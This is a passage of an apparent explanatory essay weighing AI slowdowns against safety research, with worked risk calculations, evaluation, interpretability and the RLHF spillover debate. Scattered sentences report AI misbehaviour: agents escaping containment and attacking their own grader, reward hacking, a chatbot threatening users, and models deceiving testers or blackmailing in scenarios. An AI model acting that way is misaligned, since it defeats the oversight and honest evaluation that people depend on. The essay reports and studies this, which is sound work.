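A temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrives, people think "not today" and choose a new one.

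The same thing could happen even if nobody procrastinates. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so it may be in their own interest to wait a few decades. By then, other healthy people will be in charge, and they will have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if a single country or an international body controls the timing.

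After a permanent ban, people would still control their own future, so the ban itself wouldn't be an existential catastrophe in the sense of extinction or lost control. But they would stay exposed to every other danger. If the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe were 0.1 percent, the total risk would reach 63 percent after a thousand years. Carlsmith thinks never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he also thinks people couldn't stick to that decision, because their attempts at restraint will be too leaky. If he is right that restraint won't hold, a permanent ban is one of the less likely ways for a slowdown to go wrong.

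Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Nobody has to create a regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Most of Bostrom's paper is about the deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill him, but who will die of the disease without it. He assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would let doctors cure diseases and reverse ageing. He then asks what is best for people alive today, without counting people who might be born later. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view.

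His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This depends on an enormous gain in lifespan. If people could expect only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 percent.

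In reality, people can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let P be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and let r be the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent). Bostrom's equations imply that it is worth waiting as long as

P > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

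This is much like the earlier break-even condition for a pause, except that the harm from waiting is now deaths from ordinary causes instead of the danger from existing AI.

Suppose P starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so r is 0.105. The right-hand side is then 19 percent, and P falls to that level after 9.4 years.

| Launch date | Chance that the launch kills everyone | People alive today who die before the launch | Average years of life left |
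|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | None | 700 |
| In 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 |
| In 30 years | 2% | 53% | 668 |
| Never | – | – | 40 |

Waiting 30 years makes the launch very safe, but it is slightly worse for people alive today than launching immediately, because more than half of them die before it happens.

If people value each year 3 percent less than the year before, the best wait in this example rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

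The preferred launch time also differs greatly between people. Someone with 10 years left to live would want to launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left would rather wait 12.7 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom's 2.5 percent annual death rate is questionable, because it would mean about 200 million deaths a year. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the population. Carlsmith uses 0.75 percent and thinks Bostrom's figure is too high by enough to matter.

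The two figures differ because most people alive today are fairly young. They may have 40 years left on average, but relatively few will die in the next ten. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, the best wait in the worked example rises from 9.4 years to 20, and the risk at launch falls to 6 percent. Twenty years is probably too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but 9.4 years is probably too short.

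### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research has gone at a steady rate so far, but Bostrom thinks it will go much faster once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The term usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, though he deliberately leaves it undefined. Researchers will then be able to experiment on the AGI itself and get its help, rather than studying only weaker systems. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

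On these assumptions, the best pause comes after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, and usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In some of his scenarios, speeding up AI development beforehand is also worthwhile, to reach the productive period sooner.

The pause is short because waiting gets harder to justify as the risk falls. At a 50 percent launch risk, waiting another year is worthwhile if research removes at least 2.3 percent of the remaining risk a year. At a 20 percent risk, research has to remove about 9 percent, and at a 5 percent risk, 37 percent. Bostrom also models safety tests, which, unlike a fixed launch date, let developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

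Bostrom's advice depends heavily on people being able to keep a finished AGI safely contained without deploying it. His main calculations assume that people die during the pause only from existing causes. When he doubles the death rate, the pause gets only modestly shorter. But in Gan's scenario, where the undeployed system is the danger, pausing that late makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI agents far less capable than the system Bostrom has in mind escaped in July 2026.

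If developers can't contain AGI, they should do more of their waiting before they build it. Carlsmith adds that more capable AI may make a biological catastrophe more likely, which is another reason to pause earlier. Bostrom accepts that near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous, but sees this as a reason to keep the late pause brief.

Even so, his way of counting doesn't rule out a substantial slowdown. If the risk starts at 75 percent, safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and we leave out the danger from existing AI systems, the best wait for people alive today is about four years.

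### When future generations count

Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people is a glaring moral omission when the whole human future is at risk. If future people count as much as people alive today, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now living, because it also prevents all later lives. Bostrom used to write mainly from this point of view. A footnote in the new paper cites his 2003 argument that even a very long delay can be the best choice if it makes existential catastrophe less likely.

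The same method gives a rough idea of how much this matters. For someone who wants humanity to survive and doesn't mind when superintelligence arrives, the relevant danger in waiting is the 0.1 percent yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, not the individual death rate. The table shows the best wait if launching now would carry a 50 percent risk and success would eliminate the other dangers.

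| Share of AI risk removed each year | People alive today, 2.5% death rate | People alive today, 0.75% death rate | All generations, 0.1% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | 26 years | 170 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 29 years | 64 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |

In the 10 percent row, humanity has an 81 percent chance of surviving through the launch if it launches on the date that is best under Bostrom's death rate, and a 95 percent chance if it waits 38 years. If the background risk were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the best wait for all generations would still be about 17 years.

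This table is a poor basis for planning a 170-year pause, because it assumes that safety research keeps working at the same rate throughout the wait and that nobody else launches in the meantime. Carlsmith concludes more cautiously that, in a world able to start and stop a slowdown rationally, at least a few years of delay would probably be worth it, and perhaps quite a bit more. The table does show that people who agree about every technical fact can still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

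### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Häggström was shocked to see this argument from Bostrom, who had done so much to make people care about the distant future. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses him of setting up a position that he can retreat from. In his view, readers come away thinking that AI should go faster, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

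Häggström notes that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour launching superintelligence immediately, even at a 95 percent risk of doom. This happens in the simple model when safety research achieves almost nothing, so people who wait will die anyway. Häggström thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants at least the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

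Carlsmith points out that if people valued extra centuries of life as much as Bostrom's models imply, they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they aren't. Some may not believe it is coming, but the absence of that obsession is still a good reason to doubt that the calculation captures what people want.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people killed. One reader asked about a trade in which 97 percent of humanity would certainly die so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this trade is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Most people would call the trade monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have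 descendants.

Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology proceed, even if the numbers are the same. That is fair, but his more elaborate models also add up years of life across people, so the comparison with random killing is still uncomfortable when a launch carries a 19 percent risk.

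Other readers complained that Bostrom hardly considers ways to save lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, the best wait in the worked example would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. He agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait and calculates what would happen if they arrived, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

His general defence is that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that studying the parts separately helps. He also observes that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the far future. His critics answer that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, so they can't be indifferent to whether anybody will be alive then.

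Most people probably care about both people alive today and those who might come later. Suppose people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy in the worked example for the sake of future generations. They could then wait 19.6 years instead of the 9.4 in Bostrom's answer, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 6 percent. Even a modest concern for future generations would therefore remove most of the remaining risk.

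### Progress in general

People who oppose a slowdown often argue that technology has made life longer and richer for centuries, so holding it back must be harmful. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees when it comes to people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. He calls faster AI progress a huge boon for the present generation. But he thinks the overall pace of progress makes little difference to the long-run future.

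His reason is that progress has to level off eventually. If the economy kept growing at even 1 percent of its current rate for 1 percent of the Sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as all of modern society. Once progress levels off, people's lives will be about as good whether their ancestors reached that point early or late. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, the next hundred years would have been much more pleasant, but everything after that would have happened as before, a century sooner.

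Faster progress also helps people solve problems. But Christiano argues that nearly all the problems that could permanently change the future are ones people create through technology, so faster progress brings the problems forward at almost the same rate as the solutions. He thinks the balance between technologies that create dangers and those that reduce them matters roughly ten times as much as overall speed.

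This argument applies to technological progress as a whole, where a year's delay would also delay engineered pandemics by a year. If only AI were delayed, other technologies would keep getting more dangerous in the meantime, and people would have less help from AI in dealing with them. Carlsmith's 0.1 percent a year is therefore the better starting point for the cost of an AI slowdown.

The relevant risk in delaying all progress comes from outside threats, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes or hostile aliens. Christiano puts this risk at less than 0.01 percent a year. One critic answered that even 0.01 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a thousand years. That would be a serious objection to a thousand years of stagnation, but a one-year delay adds at most 0.01 percentage points.

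## Raising understanding relative to capabilities

Bostrom's principle of differential development is to hold back dangerous technology and speed up protective technology. The idea behind it is Christiano's point about the balance between the two. In AI, the most important protective knowledge is how the systems work and how they fail. People who favour this approach think the ratio of understanding to capability matters more than how fast either grows.

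Gan's equations partly support them. In these equations, the safety knowledge a company has when it reaches a given capability depends only on the ratio of its learning speed to the speed at which it improves its AI. A company that learns twice as fast is therefore as well protected at each level as one that develops AI half as fast. But the slower company spends twice as long at each level, which adds state hazard. The results for the four combinations, using the figures in Gan's main scenario, are as follows.

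| Change at every capability level | Ratio of learning to capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 75% |
| Both twice as fast | Unchanged | 65% |
| Capability half as fast | Doubled | 43% |
| Learning twice as fast | Doubled | 32% |

The ratio matters far more than the pace here, and for any given ratio the faster company is safer. But learning twice as fast would take nine times as many safety chips, raising their share of the company's total from 5 to 45 percent. Halving the pace would free at least 37.5 percent of the company's chips, nearly the extra 40 percent needed.

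Even so, a better ratio of understanding to capabilities can't always replace restraint. Some people accept that there may be cases where humanity can survive only by holding AI back, but still reject restraint. Carlsmith says they are in effect saying that "our plan is to die" in those cases.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn Bostrom's principle into advice for governments, funders and companies. They recommend considering how technologies affect one another's risks instead of judging each one separately. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology itself less harmful, as alignment methods do for AI. Defensive technologies limit the damage from outside, as better computer security would if an AI system tried to break in. Substitutes offer similar benefits with less danger. A familiar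 example is low-emission energy, which governments have deliberately pushed ahead of fossil fuels.

The idea is much older than AI. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points to the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

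To apply the principle, people have to predict which technologies will matter and then change the order in which they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely. That is encouraging for AI, because engineers can still fix the software that language models might attack, even though nobody is going to recall the models people already use.

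Sometimes a safeguard can't be developed before the dangerous technology it protects against, because developing it requires that technology. Slowing the technology then helps before it arrives but does harm afterwards, when it mostly delays the safeguard. Amodei made a claim of this kind when he said that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

Picking a safe substitute is also hard. In 2023 Christiano thought he had found one within AI itself, in agents that use language models to work through a task in steps people can read. The alternative was a larger model trained for results, which could reach them in ways nobody could follow. He expected the agents to be much safer at any given level of capability, and thought they might become as useful as a person before anyone saw serious "reward hacking", in which a system cheats on the measure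 used to train it. Other safety researchers replied that companies would train the agents for results too. OpenAI's agents, which tried to break into their own grader in July 2026, look much more like what those researchers expected.

### Where a little more effort goes furthest

Uncertainty about whether slowing AI is good or bad is another reason to favour understanding. Suppose someone thinks a slowdown has a 60% chance of reducing risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a fifth of what it would be if they were certain the slowdown would help. There is usually less reason to worry that funding safety research will do harm.

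Safety research is also much smaller than AI research as a whole, so the same effort changes it by a larger proportion. If safety researchers spend $10 million a year and AI researchers spend $10 billion, an extra $1 million increases safety research by 10 percent. The same $1 million spent on slowing AI might reduce AI research by 0.01 percent. That is a difference of a factor of 1,000, or 5,000 after allowing for the doubt about slowing down. Supporters of this argument have more cautiously estimated the advantage at a factor of hundreds or more.

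The comparison assumes that research has diminishing returns, with the first few million dollars funding the easiest discoveries. That is usually a good assumption, but it could fail if alignment research needs a large coordinated effort before it produces any results. Opponents also pointed out that spreading a norm of caution through an enormous field might be cheap, in which case a 1 percent slowdown could cost no more than a large increase in safety research.

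The discount to a fifth is less well supported, because it assumes that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. In Gan's main example, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers risk by 35 percentage points if safety research works, and raises it by less than one point if nobody learns anything. At 60:40 odds, the expected benefit is about 21 points, or three fifths of the full 35. But a pause near the end of the takeoff period raises risk by 15 points even if safety research works.

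The argument is also about small changes. One donor can't do much to slow a $10 billion field, but a legislature could cut the number of research chips by three quarters by capping them. People deciding where to work or donate should therefore take this argument much more seriously than governments should.

### How small safety research is now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time technical safety researchers, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 people work on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. These are rough estimates from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader estimated from past revisions that the true total might be 1.5 to 2 times as high. The analysis counts only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, which has since been moving many more people to safety work.

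Capability research may have grown faster still. The same analysis estimates that technical safety staff grew 21 percent a year, and another reader estimated 30 to 40 percent for capability researchers. If both figures are right, safety research has been shrinking relative to capability research by 7 to 14 percent a year, while differential development calls for it to grow.

Staff numbers leave out computing power, which is the scarcer resource at the leading companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the company's 6% estimate covers the week of 13 to 20 July. The estimate depends on best-effort labels for a single week, as Gan notes, so it could easily be off by a few points. It is still well below what people have promised or asked for. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to aligning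 superintelligence, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Publications are easier to count than chips but are probably a less reliable measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to identify which of the companies' papers are about safety from their titles. A company that publishes its safety work and keeps its best capability research secret will look more concerned with safety than it is.

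At 6 percent, Anthropic's other research uses about 16 times as many chips as its safety research. An extra chip therefore makes about 16 times as much proportional difference to safety research, or 80 times after the discount for doubt about slowing down. Safety research is still much smaller than other research, at least at Anthropic, but the advantage of giving it an extra chip is far below the thousands in the $10 million example. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. If safety research got 6 percent of that, Anthropic alone spent about $250 million on it.

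### Whose chips to use

A company can devote more chips to safety by diverting chips that serve customers, which doesn't delay AI, or chips used for capability research. Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose for a given reduction in danger.

In the main comparison, customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. With a fixed split, taking the chips from customers raises the share of all chips used for safety from 5 to 14.8 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent.

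Doing most of the safety work early lowers it further, to 51 percent, for the same loss of service. In the best plan Gan found, the company starts with more than a third of its chips on safety and returns that share to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range. Early knowledge protects people from nearly all the danger still to come. Moving chips to safety early also affects customers less, because the company has fewer chips then and its models are weaker.

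Starting from the 14.8 percent split, each chip taken from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than one taken from customers, because slower progress also gives researchers more time before each new capability. But customers have to wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when Gan assumes the company no longer needs chips for capability research and can give them to customers.

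So capability research should give up chips when this delay harms customers little. One such case is when customers couldn't use the freed chips anyway, perhaps because the company designed its data centres for training. Another is when capability research already has so many chips that losing a few hardly slows it. In Gan's scenario, this happens once capability research uses more than 64 percent of the total.

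Anthropic may be past that point. According to its stock-market filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent. Gan still sees the accounts as a reason to take chips from capability research, because Anthropic's customers already want more computing power than it can supply.

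If the government wants a much bigger safety effort, some of the chips should also come from capability research. Each further cut hurts customers more than the last, and once they have lost about 30 percent of their service, capability research becomes the less harmful source, even if customers could use every freed chip. With a limit of 69 percent, the best plan that takes chips only from customers leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 21 percent for the best plan that also slows capability research.

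All this depends on safety research working reasonably well. If the research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking chips from customers reduces the hazard more, because a slowdown then mainly prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems.

A regulator wouldn't need to know the exact productivity to choose a sensible split. Gan tries ten versions of the scenario in which safety research has no effect on capabilities, and the split chosen in advance is never more than 0.28 points worse than the best one on the same list. Choosing a good split is much easier than guaranteeing safety, though. When danger continues after the takeoff period, the split chosen for the 11.5 percent limit still leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

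### Publishing what AI systems can do

Some understanding work takes very little computing power. For example, testers can find out what existing systems can do and share the results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), whose authors included Christiano, Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called on developers to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and manipulation, and whether it is inclined to use them to cause harm.

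*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes using test results to decide when AI developers pause and resume work. A developer whose model fails a set of tests would pause some of its research and development. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work. They would all resume once they had studied the danger, added precautions and met certain safety thresholds.

Good tests also help capability researchers. They show which weaknesses to work on, and impressive results attract investment. Christiano argued in 2023 that publishing was worth it anyway. He wanted testers to share their tasks, results, and observations about what agents did well and badly, and even small improvements to agent design if these were hard to separate from the rest.

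Christiano's main reason was that underestimating AI is dangerous. A company that thinks its model is weak won't protect it properly from theft. Even a careful company might wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments also tend to act on what AI can visibly do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

He expected publication to speed up progress much less than people feared, because outsiders learn the most from it, while those pushing hardest for faster AI already know what the models can do. Extra investment now would also use up easy improvements that companies would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day in 2023 through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and that a day with very powerful systems would be worth at least two days in 2023. On those figures,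 the half day gained later is worth at least as much as the day lost in 2023, so the acceleration does no net harm. But he was sympathetic to estimates of the later slowdown from zero to 0.9 of a day, and at zero nothing would make up for the lost day.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that publishing did 5 to 10 times as much good as harm. He had a stake in the answer, since he had helped set up the testing group that became METR, but at least one safety researcher who disagreed with him about agents thought he was right about publishing. If the good is several times the harm, people might reasonably halve or double the estimate of acceleration and still reach the same conclusion.

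The companies are more protective of their methods. By 2023 Anthropic said it rarely published capability research, to avoid speeding up AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. This caution is compatible with Christiano's position if a company can say what its model does without explaining how to build it, though in practice the two can be hard to separate.

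### Evaluators inside the companies

METR encountered this problem in 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

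METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it explained that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Outsiders therefore know what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. Even with full access, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

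This is still much better than relying on companies to describe themselves. As of August, Epoch AI's independent measurements had shown no recent acceleration. METR, which worked inside the company until late October, found a doubling. The two groups measured different things, so METR's result doesn't prove Epoch AI wrong. But a regulator that planned to slow AI only when progress visibly accelerated could have reached opposite decisions depending on which measurement it used.

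Independent evaluation has so far influenced arguments about rules more than the pace of any company. Amodei called for pacing nearly two months before METR published its report, so the report can't be why he changed his mind. The report has mattered in the dispute over whether to cap research chips or make new models wait. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. A company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse that access.

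Publishing figures regularly would make refusal more obvious. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and where the computing power goes. In the July snapshot, AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing power, twice as much as safety work. Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations verify such figures, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. If other companies did the same, people could see whether the ratio of understanding to capability was rising.

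### The race to see inside models

Testing can show what a model does, but a deceptive model may behave well until the test is over. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares such testing to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. In April 2025, when he wrote the essay, he thought AI progress was "driven by forces too powerful to stop", but that people could still choose the order in which they built things. He wanted researchers to learn to understand the inner workings of AI models before they became overwhelmingly powerful.

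Models are hard to understand because nobody writes their reasoning by hand. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, and each part of the model usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. Anthropic's researchers found about 30 million combinations of parts that stood for recognisable ideas in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. They thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

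Researchers had also begun to trace how ideas connect inside a model. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one part of the model links "Dallas" to "Texas", and others then lead from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". In a more practical exercise, one team deliberately planted a hidden flaw in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

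Amodei hoped researchers would turn this into something like an MRI scan for AI, which could reliably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. He wrote that some readers find the arguments about deception completely convincing and others find them laughable, because nobody can look inside a model and catch it planning to deceive people. A working scan could also give both sides evidence, and governments would find it easier to agree on restraint if they agreed about the danger.

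He was willing to bet on such a scan between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had set a more modest goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Its interpretability team later moved towards short-term tools, which might serve that goal better than the full scan.

In 2025 Amodei proposed closing the gap by putting more people and money into interpretability, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and keeping advanced chips from China. He thought export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before going further. But by his own dates, if powerful AI arrived by 2027, interpretability would be ready at least three years too late. The lead would be enough only if interpretability advanced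 faster than he expected or AI advanced more slowly. In September 2026 he asked the companies to slow down.

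## When safety research also speeds up capabilities

Differential development works only if people can improve their understanding of AI without improving its capabilities as much. Safety research sometimes also makes AI more capable, an effect researchers call spillover. If the spillover is large enough, a safety project can speed up the arrival of dangerous systems more than it speeds up the work of making them safe.

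### How spillover happens

Safety research speeds up capabilities most directly when it makes models more useful. A model that does what people ask is safer than one that ignores them, but it is also a better product, and its developer can spend the extra revenue and investment on the next model.

Researchers who learn what goes on inside a model may also find ways to improve its design or training.

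Finally, safety work can remove a reason to wait. Gan notes that Anthropic's stock-market filing describes delaying releases so that safety measures could keep pace. When releases wait for safety measures, better measures allow earlier releases. A limit on monthly risk is designed to work this way, causing less delay as safety research gets more productive. Under such a limit, companies would use much of the extra knowledge to go faster, though people would also spend fewer months close to the limit.

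### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

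Christiano (2023), who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work two months later in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had always expected simple versions of the method to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of what a very capable AI does. But he thought researchers had to get the simple version working before they could make much progress on the harder problems. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same technical components. RLHF also produces realistic failures to study, such as models that learn to mislead the people scoring them.

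He thought the acceleration was small, because other people would soon have developed RLHF and companies could have got nearly the same results by training models to imitate good conversations. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also made a version of the overhang argument, that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly.

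Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the models before it, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and drawn roughly $10 billion of investment into AI. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. The only other leading company to develop it was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

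Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it first seemed. Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure once he realised that Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

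In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which insulted and threatened some of its users. An outside researcher guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, using the next-best methods. If so, as Habryka pointed out, imitation was a much poorer substitute than Christiano had thought. RLHF soon became a standard step in training chatbots, which is good evidence that it was commercially valuable but doesn't settle whether someone else would have developed it a few months later.

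The benefits to safety also took longer than Christiano had hoped. He conceded that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on models the size of GPT-3, and that he had underestimated how large the models needed to be by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF. He found this the most convincing argument that his work hadn't done much good. By 2026 researchers were studying the failures he had in mind, including agents that attack their own graders, but it is hard to credit much of that research to an early start on RLHF.

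### Safety scores that rise with capability

Spillover is harder to notice if people can't tell a safer model from a more capable one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often safety benchmarks fail to distinguish the two. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score, then calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with it. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the models in the same order, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed.

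Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was about 0.68, and Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. The table shows some of their results, with scores arranged so that higher always means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
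| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts by people to talk it into causing harm | −0.31 |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer back to them | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The MT-Bench result is directly relevant to RLHF, which trains models to give answers people prefer. A company could raise its score on such a test just by building a larger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

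A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The Brier score is one test of whether a model is appropriately confident, but it also improves when the model gets more questions right, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.96. Another test, which measures only the gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.20.

These correlations show only that more capable models tend to score better on some tests and worse on others, not that safety research speeds up AI. They are more useful for choosing what to work on. A problem that shrinks as models improve needs less help from safety researchers than one that grows, such as models telling users what they want to hear.

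Newer measurements show similarly mixed results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. The more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One popular bias score correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias, yet it is often the only bias score companies report when they release a model.

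For agents, capability seems to bring little safety by itself. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with more knowledge were better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but no better at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding these behaviours was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40, so the negative relation may not be real. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 agent benchmarks and notes that on several of them, more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. Safety researchers who work on agents are therefore probably working on problems that larger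 models would not solve anyway.

### What interpretability has done for capability

Interpretability has produced some capability gains. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several studies from 2025 as initial successes. One used a model's attention, which determines which earlier words it draws on, to adjust its rewards during training. Another used attention to choose which attempts at a problem to sample during training. In a third, researchers used activity in the model's middle layers to work out what it would do if it answered from those layers.

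Safety research may also reduce capabilities instead of speeding them up. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), models designed to be interpretable usually perform worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. A company that chose such a design would gain understanding but lose capability.

None of this has improved capabilities as much as RLHF did. But a company that found a much better way to train models by looking inside them would have little reason to announce it, so published studies probably understate how much this kind of research speeds up capabilities.

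### When a project still lowers risk

The break-even condition for a pause also applies to spillover, because speeding up AI is the reverse of delaying it. Suppose a project adds ΔS of safety knowledge and makes every later capability arrive d months earlier. As before, A is the hazard still ahead, w is the monthly hazard from the current system, and m is the safety knowledge that other research adds each month.

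The project's knowledge removes about ΔS · A of future hazard. But every later system now arrives with d fewer months of other safety research behind it, which adds d · m · A. People also spend d fewer months waiting with the current system, which removes d · w. The project therefore lowers risk when

ΔS · A > d · (m · A − w)

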